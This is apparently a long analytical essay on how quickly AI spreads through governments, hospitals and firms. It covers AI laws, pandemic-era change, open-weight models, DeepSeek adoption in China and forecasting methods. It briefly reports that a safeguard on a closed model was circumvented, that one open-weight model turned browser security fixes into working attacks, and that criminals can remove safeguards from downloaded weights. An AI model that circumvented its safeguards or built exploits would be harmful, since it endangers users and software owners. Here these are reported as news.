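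Campaigns may not keep using AI-made ads. FiftyPlusOne points to growing evidence that these ads can backfire because Americans distrust AI. Republican-affiliated groups were behind about 90% of the ads, so it's too early to call them a normal part of campaigning.

### Laws and public agencies

New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill was introduced in March 2025 and will take effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months later. The legislature took only about three of those months, passing the bill in June 2025. The governor then negotiated changes and signed it in December 2025, and companies got another year to prepare. Even if AI had drafted the bill in an afternoon, the law would not have taken effect much sooner.

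California moved more quickly, and its comparable law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, about a year after it was introduced. But legislators could build on the debate over a more demanding bill, which the governor had vetoed in September 2024.

The European Union has been much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards for complying with them were not ready, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The amendment moved the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that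 other safety laws already cover.

The same amendment shows that the EU can move faster on a narrow question. Around New Year 2026, users used X's chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Legislators added a ban on "nudification" apps to the amendment, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the scandal. Such a ban needs no technical standards, few companies defend the product, and legislators could attach the ban to a bill already in progress.

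Evidence on how governments use AI themselves is thinner. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American federal government, counted 32 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024, but one "use" may be a trial with a dozen staff or a tool for a whole department. Surveys of firms count companies, so we can't use these figures to work out how far agencies lag behind the private sector. Some governments have installed AI quickly. Many Chinese hospitals and local governments took up DeepSeek's open-weight models within weeks in early 2025.

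### What the pandemic showed

Institutions can change within weeks when they have to. MIT announced on 10 March 2020 that it would move its classes online, and classes resumed online on 30 March. After ChatGPT's launch, MIT took 3 years and 9 months to publish a plan for teaching with AI.

The change was just as sudden elsewhere. Americans worked about 7% of their paid days from home in 2019 and about 60% in May 2020. According to the federal health department, telemedicine's share of primary care visits by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, rose from 0.1% in February 2020 to more than 43% in April. The technology for video calls had existed for years, but it was only in March that Medicare began to pay for calls to patients at home across the country and regulators relaxed rules on privacy and licensing.

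Much of this later reversed. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) found that by mid-2023 Americans worked 28% of paid days from home, so about two-fifths of the initial jump had lasted. Telemedicine fell back further, from almost half of Medicare patients using it in the second quarter of 2020 to about 13% in the last quarter of 2023. MIT, like most universities, went back to teaching in classrooms.

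Barrero and colleagues explain that remote work lasted partly because it went better than people had expected. Employers and workers had also bought equipment and learned how to use it, and working from home had lost its stigma. A shock can thus get people to try something they would otherwise have put off for years, but whether they keep doing it depends on how well it works.

The pandemic is weaker evidence for a hard take-off than these figures suggest, because most organisations changed where people worked more than how they worked together. An insurance clerk who began working from home still processed the same kinds of claims for the same manager. Remote work easily meets the two-part test's condition on adoption but only partly meets its condition on change.

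#### Whether AI is a comparable shock

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic suddenly made it dangerous, and often illegal, for almost everyone to carry on as before. AI has not done this, so a hospital that ignores a new model can open as usual the next day, and so can the hospitals it works with. Managers in 2020 could also defend hasty decisions by pointing to the emergency, whereas a manager who rushes AI into a ward today will have to answer for any harm.

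MIT's committee sees AI as an abrupt shock. Its report says that society adapted gradually to the computer, whereas generative AI has gained more than a billion users in under four years. But a technology can reach people suddenly without forcing their institutions to respond, as MIT's own slow start illustrates.

AI might still produce the kind of shock that makes institutions in a particular field change quickly. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Mathematicians all heard the news in the same week, and De Bie cited it when asking authors to disclose their use of AI. A cyberattack that forced every bank to replace its software within days could have a stronger effect, and so could a cheap AI worker that let one firm undercut the rest of its industry.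 After such a cyberattack, regulators would probably waive rules, as they did in 2020. They would have less reason to do so when one firm undercut the others, because competition harms firms without endangering the public.

### AI tools for making decisions together

All these cases involve existing institutions, but some people hope AI will also help create new ones quickly by making it easier to reach agreement. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues for speeding up the development of AI that helps people forecast, negotiate and coordinate, so that societies can keep up with the dangers of AI.

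Suppose 30 towns share a river and want a joint body to manage it. There are 435 pairs of towns, far too many for officials to arrange separate talks between each pair. If each town gave an AI delegate its priorities, the delegates could hold all 435 conversations overnight and look for trades, such as one town giving up water in August in return for flood protection in March. Forecasting tools could estimate how each draft agreement would work in a drought. Each town could also give its minimum terms to a system that all the towns trusted, which would reveal only whether a deal was possible. Officials would then start with a few workable drafts.

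*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 991 people answered forecasting questions. Those who could consult an advanced language model were 24–28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker one. A version designed to give overconfident and biased advice also improved accuracy, so it isn't clear why the tool worked.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial of using AI to help people reach agreement, which tested Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine". British participants in small groups each wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might share, predicted how each member would rank them, and combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The members criticised the winning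 draft and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage was modest, and the mediators were other participants without professional training. The statements were also not binding, so the groups had nothing to lose by agreeing.

Taiwan has tied such methods more closely to real decisions. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people joined a one-day online discussion of fraudulent advertisements, many of them deepfakes of celebrities. They talked in small groups moderated by software. In July the parliament passed a law on fraud that made platforms verify who pays for advertisements. Four months is quick for a law, but the public was already angry about the scams and the government wanted to act, so the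 discussion may have done more to build support for the law than to speed it up.

#### Why legitimacy takes time

The main objection is that people have to accept a decision, which takes longer than drafting it. Those who lose need to believe they had a fair chance to argue their case, and most people affected by a decision never take part in making it.

When Ireland decided to legalise abortion, the steps after its citizens' assembly took longer than the assembly itself. The assembly's 99 members discussed the question over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. A parliamentary committee then worked until December, and two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum in May 2018. If AI had cut the five weekends to one, the assembly might have finished five months earlier, but the remaining 13 months would have been just as long. During those months, the rest of the country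 debated the question that the assembly had already discussed. The losing side largely accepted the referendum result.

People take longer to accept a decision as legitimate when the stakes are higher and when it binds more people. The Mathathon's organisers and critics settled their dispute in about a month, because the agreement bound only volunteers and both sides respected the professors who brought them together. Thirty towns, for example, might let AI delegates draft a water-sharing agreement if any town could leave after a year, but they would be much more careful about a permanent body that could tax their residents.

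People may come to trust such tools after seeing them work, as they came to accept video calls with a doctor. A council could start with minor decisions, publish every draft and let residents appeal to a person. But it would take several rounds, with each group losing some decisions, before anyone could tell whether the losers still accepted the process.

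## What open-weight models add to the speed of spread

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make new AI capabilities available to most organisations a few months after a leading company first sells them. They have done much less to change how those organisations work. In early 2025, a third of China's top 100 hospitals installed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek within a month. But in a later survey of Chinese medical staff, about 80% had never used DeepSeek to help write patients' records.

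### From a download to a working tool

Suppose a regional hospital in Vietnam wants AI to summarise patients' records. If it chooses a closed model, it needs a contract with a provider that serves Vietnam and usually has to send the records to the provider's computers.

To adopt an open-weight model, a hospital starts by downloading a file. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file is 671 gigabytes and would take about an hour and a half to download at a gigabit per second. DeepSeek spent millions of dollars on training, but an extra copy costs almost nothing. The hospital doesn't need DeepSeek's permission, and DeepSeek may never learn that the hospital uses its model.

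The hospital can then run the model on its own machines, so the records never leave the building. The PLA General Hospital, a military hospital in Beijing, runs R1 this way and requires its data to stay inside the hospital, according to *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*.

The hospital's engineers can also train the model further on Vietnamese notes and local abbreviations. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and has picked favourable examples, but few commercial suppliers would have served these users. Mozilla also found that none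 of 16 notable open-weight releases had fully documented training data, so users can adjust these models but can't rebuild them.

Open-weight models lower prices even for people who never download one, because any hosting company can offer the same model and the hosts have to compete on price. When DeepSeek released R1, it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In September 2026, by Mozilla's figures, an open-weight model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a general index of capability and cost 30% as much. Many people still pay for the best closed models because these keep making more valuable tasks possible, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models.

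Finally, nobody can recall the model once copies are in circulation. The Vietnamese hospital can count on having exactly the same model in five years, but a criminal can keep a copy too and remove its safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

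### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can stop the use of a closed model almost at once. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Fable 5 was unavailable within hours, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order to reporters.

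Officials told Anthropic that they acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which are meant to keep users from the cyberattack abilities of the underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other companies' models had similar abilities. The company argued that the order's breadth forced it to disable both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its older models stayed available.

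The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the Commerce Secretary lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

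Customers therefore lost the models for almost three weeks. The models had been out for only days, so few customers can have come to depend on them, and most could go back to an older one. A year later, the same order would have done far more damage to a firm that had rebuilt its claims department around Fable 5.

The US government could not have withdrawn an open-weight model in this way. It could have banned American companies from hosting the model, but the hospital in Vietnam would still have had its copy. Governments can therefore slow a very fast transition by restricting access to closed models, but they lose this option once a model's weights are released. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

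The episode may also make foreign institutions less willing to rely on closed American models. A ministry in Paris or Jakarta has good reason not to reorganise its work around a service that the United States can cut off in an evening.

### What a free download does not supply

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. R1's weights take up 671 gigabytes, so holding them requires nine AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and handling users' requests takes additional memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would fill 35 such chips at the same precision.

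Hospitals with less money can use smaller models, which are usually less capable. Of ten Chinese hospitals of different levels, two chose the full version of R1, and seven chose versions with 70 billion or 32 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter version fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on consumer hardware matched the performance of the best AI within a year. The cost of hardware may therefore delay a small clinic's access to that performance by about a year rather than permanently prevent it.

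An organisation that runs its own model also needs people who can install it, connect it to existing software and protect it from attack. Wong Tien Yin of Tsinghua University and colleagues warned in the medical journal JAMA that running DeepSeek on site shifts responsibility for security to individual hospitals, many of which lack the means to handle it. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) calls their paper a rare voice of caution in China.

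Liability is another obstacle. A hospital that buys software can ask the supplier to accept some liability for errors, but open-weight licences usually exclude any warranty. If R1 contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the hospital can't expect DeepSeek to pay. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* examines the legal exposure of hospitals in China, using the country's laws and court cases.

A hosting company can supply the chips and engineers to run an open-weight model, and sometimes a guarantee. But users then have to send their data to the host, which can also withdraw the service. Many users therefore still have to choose between convenience and control, as they did before open weights existed, though they now have more hosts to choose from.

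### How far behind closed models they are

Open-weight models also reach each level of capability later than closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this delay with an index that combines many tests on a fixed scale. For each open-weight model, the delay runs from the first day a closed model with at least the same score was publicly available to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

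Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model appeared in the following month, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. Because the lag grows until a better open-weight model is released, measuring it on release day always gives the lowest figure.

Moonshot had launched the model as a product on 23 October, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so people who wanted their own copy had to wait another 12 days. That wait was less than a fifth of the 64 days, and Moonshot needed the rest to build a model that good. The company had also removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%.

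Epoch AI finds a longer lag with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months. Epoch AI used a lenient standard, counting an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of simulated repeats of the tests. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score.

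Other estimates cover particular abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on hacking tests. The British government's AI Security Institute does too, and Semafor reports its results in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The forum post *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

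| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Hacking, as tested by the AI Security Institute | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
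| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The gap between results on public and private tests suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests. An office's own work is more like a private test, so the lag that matters to a hospital or an insurer is probably longer than Raschka's three months.

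#### How long a few companies can keep a capability to themselves

The lag between closed and open-weight models puts a rough upper limit on how long a few companies can control a capability after they start selling it. If a developer releases a model that can run a payroll department, and open-weight models are six months behind, then anyone with enough hardware can run a model with that ability within about six months. A single company often loses exclusive control sooner, because closed rivals may catch up first.

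The limit applies only to models that companies release. If a developer uses a model privately for three months before selling it, and open-weight models catch up six months after that, the developer has had the capability for nine months. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for much of 2027. These measurements compare models on public sale, so they could not detect such a lead.

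The gap in ability can also widen while the lag stays constant. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If AI began to improve itself and the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would mean that closed models could complete tasks about 21 times as long. Companies without access to the best closed models might then no longer be able to compete.

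At the present pace of change, the lag between closed and open-weight models matters little to most institutions. A hospital that takes two years to choose and approve a system loses little by waiting another six months for an open-weight version. In a hard take-off that lasted one year, six months would be half of the transition.

#### The American rule on remote chips

The lag may grow because most of the best open-weight developers are Chinese and need American chips. They had been able to rent time on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China instead of importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major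 releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The effect on the lag could be large. Suppose Moonshot were the only developer of open-weight models, and each new model was three months behind at release. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from three months to nine before the next release and would average six. With yearly releases, it would grow to 15 months and average nine. Less computing power might also make each new model weaker at release, which would add to the lag.

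But Moonshot has competitors, some of them American. Amazon, for example, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Ergo was 175 days behind on release by Raschka's measure. The lag would therefore roughly double from the present three months if Chinese developers stopped releasing models altogether. The rule does not affect copies people already have, so it can slow the arrival of new capabilities but not the spread of existing ones.

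### How much people use open-weight models

Use of open-weight models is harder to measure than their capability, because developers can't see how downloaded copies are used. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. That figure is a poor guide to the number of users, since one company's software may download the same model thousands of times.

Records from services that run models are more informative, but they differ widely. OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets programmers send requests to many models, found that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic by late 2025. Menlo Ventures, an investment company, put their share of use among large firms at only 11% that year, down from 19% in 2024. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, which sells closed models, but bias in its survey is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Programmers on OpenRouter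 can switch models by changing a line of code, and many want the cheapest one, whereas large firms need contracts and support and may already buy AI from their office software supplier.

Both shares are a year old, and open-weight models have improved a lot since. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that Fireworks, a company best known for hosting open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or about 5,000 for every person on Earth. Most of this must come from software that calls the models automatically, because few people read or write that much. Heavy use of open-weight models may therefore be growing inside products whose users don't know which model is behind them.

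### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals and government offices

China in early 2025 is the best-documented case of institutions adopting an open-weight model. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and social media accounts of the country's top 100 hospitals for announcements that they were using DeepSeek, and dated each one. The first came on 10 February, three weeks after the release of R1.

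Local governments adopted DeepSeek's models just as fast. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, installed R1 in early February to support more than 20,000 civil servants, according to China Daily (2025). *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reports that a Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March. The table combines these counts with others from the same months.

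| Date in 2025 | Hospitals using DeepSeek | Governments using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | First of the top 100 | – |
| 17 February | – | At least 8 cities |
| 25 February | More than 90 | – |
| Early March | At least 300 | 72 provinces and cities |
| 10 March | 33 of the top 100 | – |
| 28 June | 48 of the top 100 | – |

Among the top 100 hospitals, the number using DeepSeek rose from one to 33 in four weeks. At that pace, adoption following an S-shaped curve would rise from 10% to 90% in about a month. Only 15 more of these hospitals announced a deployment between March and the end of June. At that much slower pace, the same rise would take about two years. Some hospitals may have installed DeepSeek later without announcing it, since it was no longer news.

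The totals are also less impressive as shares. The 300 hospitals are under 1% of China's more than 38,000, and most of the country's more than 300 city-level governments were not on the think tank's list.

#### Why it went so quickly

Open weights were probably necessary for this speed. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, whereas a hospital could start using an open-weight model as soon as it had the machines to run it. Of the 58 hospital deployments that Jiang and colleagues found, 37 ran on private systems. In their announcements, the hospitals did not specify whether the other 21 did.

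Political pressure also sped adoption. In Zhengzhou, Henan's capital, the Communist Party chief urged senior officials to master models such as DeepSeek and use them in making decisions, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025). DeepSeek had just become a source of national pride, so a hospital director or mayor could gain prestige by adopting it early. Open-weight models in other countries have rarely had that advantage.

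DeepSeek's popularity with the public is weaker evidence that open weights speed up the spread of AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) finds that DeepSeek's launch sped up the growth of AI use worldwide, and especially in China. But many of the new users presumably used DeepSeek's own free app, which a company could offer just as easily with a closed model.

#### Whether the use was deep

Of the 58 DeepSeek deployments that hospitals announced, 60% were meant to help with diagnosis, 50% with writing records and 40% with recommending treatment. Only 36% of the announcements clearly mentioned any assessment before the system went live, and none explained how the hospital had done it. Either hospitals were using a barely tested model to help with diagnosis, or doctors were not relying on it much.

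A survey of 571 medical professionals at 102 Chinese institutions supports the second explanation, at least for paperwork. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* that 43% worked where DeepSeek was installed, but only about 20% had ever used it to help write medical records. Even if all of those users worked at institutions that had installed it, about half of the respondents there had never used it for this. The researchers recruited through professional networks and online platforms, so the sample may not be typical, and respondents may have used DeepSeek for other things.

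Equipment sales point the same way. Many Chinese institutions bought DeepSeek as an "all-in-one machine", a computer with the model already installed. Sellers received hundreds of enquiries a day in early March 2025, but only a dozen or so a day from April. A Chinese technology journalist asked many industry insiders about repeat sales and found only one, of two machines that a leading vendor sold to a research institute. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, the ChinAI newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding translated and discussed the journalist's article, concludes that the first buyers mostly wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek. Ding has long argued that technologies spread slowly, and these sales exclude institutions that used DeepSeek through the cloud, but satisfied customers would normally have bought more machines.

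Some governments did adopt the model. Guiyang used it in a chatbot, a public hotline and an emergency dispatch system, and Beijing's city government used it to help businesses register and fill in forms. These tools may well save time, but the offices using them still make decisions in the same way.

By October 2025 the central government was worried about waste. In *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China and the national planning agency warn officials against "digital formalism", which includes building redundant systems and forcing staff to use them. Under the guidelines, county governments should in principle share the models of the government above them instead of installing their own. This limits the freedom counties had eight months earlier, when DeepSeek's licence let any of them install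 a model without asking permission.

### Faster access and slower reorganisation

The Chinese case shows that open weights can make deployment very fast while diffusion, which includes changes to the work itself, lags far behind. A different hospital project suggests what the Chinese case was missing. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) followed the launch of Scout in a health system with several hospitals. Scout is an AI tool that searches and summarises patients' records. In the first 29 days, 1,768 clinical staff started using it. Of the care practitioners who completed the required course, 78% went on to use it, half of them within two days.

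Yeh and colleagues attribute Scout's uptake to clinicians helping to design the tasks, central support for users, and training provided along with access. An organisation has to provide all of these whether its model is open or closed. They counted people who tried Scout, which doesn't show that the hospitals reorganised either. But the contrast with the Chinese survey suggests that preparation affects use more than the type of licence does.

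Open weights could still speed up reorganisation. A hospital that redesigns its admissions process around a model needs to know that the model will behave the same way next year. If it has its own copy, it can keep the old version until it has tested a new one and is ready to switch, whereas the provider of a closed model decides when to retire it. Engineers can also build an open-weight model into equipment that has to work without an internet connection.

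The low price of open-weight models adds little to the speed of spread where closed models are already much cheaper than people. Suppose a clerk's work on an insurance claim costs $20, and a closed model can do it for $1. An open-weight model that does it for 30 cents saves another 70 cents, but an insurer that has not reorganised to save $19 is unlikely to do so for $19.70. The lower price makes more difference to work that nobody would pay a person to do, such as rereading ten million old claims to look for errors. Nathan Lambert expects open-weight models to gain ground in this sort of repetitive, automated work (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026).

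The strongest argument that open-weight models affect reorganisation concerns institutions that can't use closed models at all. If the law forbids a court to send its files to an outside company, better closed models will never change how the court works. Running an open-weight model on the court's own machines removes that obstacle, but the judges still have to decide which tasks to give it, who checks the results and what a litigant can do about a mistake.

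## How forecasters estimate the speed of spread

Most forecasts about AI estimate when it will be able to do something, and very few estimate when people will be using it or how long the change will take once it begins. Anyone forecasting the spread of AI therefore has to assume some delay between capability and use, and the main methods treat this delay very differently.

| Method | Main inputs | Delay between capability and use |
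|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | Researchers' own estimates | The wording usually excludes it |
| Forecasting panels | Repeated estimates from experts and skilled forecasters | Some questions ask directly about use |
| Growth models | Computing power, investment and the range of tasks | Usually none, apart from the time it takes to build things |
| Revenue extrapolation | AI companies' past sales | Included, because customers rarely pay before they use a product |
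| Historical analogy | Earlier technologies | Copied from those technologies |
| Scenarios | A chain of imagined events | The author decides it for each institution |

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when the same would be true of every occupation, which the survey calls full automation of labour. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average probability reached 50% in 2047 for tasks, but not until 2116 for occupations.

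Respondents to both questions were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither date should include any delay in adoption. The 69 years between the dates should therefore not be read as the time AI would take to spread. Sarma and colleagues come close to reading them that way when they write that the 2116 estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability.

The two questions also describe nearly the same event. An accountant's job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do the job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much, but they think the gap looks like an effect of the wording. They mention several possible causes:

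- Before estimating a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon's day may make full automation seem further away.
- People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold back science.
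- Some respondents may have had adoption in mind despite the instruction.

Nobody can therefore divide the 69 years into a part due to diffusion and a part due to wording. Wording can have large effects. The average forecast reached a 50% chance of machines doing every task after 34 years when respondents estimated the probability for a given year, but after only 17 when they estimated the year for a given probability. The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations has exceeded 60 years in all three surveys since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers in which full automation of labour was 122 years away.

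The 2116 date is also unstable, since a similar survey a year earlier gave 2164. That 48-year shift makes the estimate a poor basis for planning, even if there were good reasons for it.

A survey could estimate the delay by asking the same people for two dates, such as when AI will be able to do most bookkeeping and when it will actually do it. But AI researchers would be a questionable choice of respondents, because their expertise is in building AI and they may know no more than anyone else about how a hospital buys software.

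### Panels that ask about use

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched a three-year panel in June 2025. The institute regularly questions the panel's AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament organised by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. By November 2025 the panel had completed three rounds of questions, the third on AI's adoption and social effects.

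In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. If that share followed an S-shaped curve towards 100%, it would take about 16 years to go from 10% to 90%. The question is unusually useful because it measures hours of use rather than the number of users. At 18% of hours, AI would not be the normal way of working in most jobs, so the median expert did not expect an economy-wide hard take-off by 2030.

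According to Sarma and colleagues, the median expert on the panel still thought that by 2040 AI's effects would be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". Change on that scale can be slow; electricity took decades to change almost everything.

One weakness of such panels is that a small difference in a question can change what the answers mean. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid) as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. It first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, then corrected this after readers pointed out the mistake, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share can differ a lot from the probability, because someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call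 it rapid.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts about more advanced AI. The forecasters estimated when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. They expected success much sooner in software. The median expert thought that by 2030 AI would complete 80% of programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

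The two-decade gap between these answers reflects the forecasters' belief that AI's skill at long programming tasks will take a long time to extend to every other office job. The gap doesn't measure a delay in adoption either, because both questions concern what AI can do.

The institute and researchers from several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago ran a separate survey on the economic effects of AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Including economists makes sense because they study how technologies affect firms and wages, while AI experts know more about what AI will be able to do.

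Conditional questions can also separate the two subjects. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated what would happen to society if AI research sped up in various ways. If two people accept the same assumption about AI but predict different effects, they must disagree about what happens after AI becomes capable, which includes how it spreads. Eighteen people are too few for a reliable estimate, but larger surveys could use the same design.

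### Growth models

Growth models calculate how AI and the economy would develop under stated assumptions. Tom Davidson's model of take-off speeds and Epoch AI's GATE both start from "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

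#### Davidson's model

Davidson published his model in 2023. Its most important input is the gap between AI that could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew at a constant rate, the time between the two would be:

years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth factor)

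A 10,000-fold gap takes 5.7 years to close at fivefold yearly growth, 3.1 years at 20-fold and 2 years at 100-fold. Davidson expected growth to exceed fivefold and thought it might reach 100-fold. In the full model, growth also speeds up because AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. This feedback shortens the take-off by a factor of about 2.5.

Davidson gave about a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than a year, a 50% chance that it would take less than three years, and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten. These estimates are conditional on AI being able to do all cognitive tasks by 2100.

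The calculation covers tasks AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Davidson separately guessed that people would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, provided that AI remained under human control. On an S-shaped curve, this means about ten years from 10% to 90%. He expected the usual lags, opposition from workers and organisations that stood to lose, and caution about letting AI make decisions.

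Sarma and colleagues cite Davidson's model in support of rapid diffusion, but Davidson himself guessed that diffusion would be moderately paced, taking about three times as long as his median estimate for capability. He wasn't confident in this guess, because a very capable AI might persuade regulators with good arguments, or a developer might at first keep its AI for research. Cotra worries about the second possibility.

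The model's main weakness is that its results depend on numbers nobody has measured, like the amount of computation needed to train such an AI. When Davidson divided his estimate of that amount by 100,000, the chance of a take-off in under a year rose from 25% to 40%.

#### GATE

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) adds a model of the whole world economy, which relies mainly on four equations. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which make AI more capable. AI then takes over more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

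The first concerns research. The efficiency of software, S, improves at this rate:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

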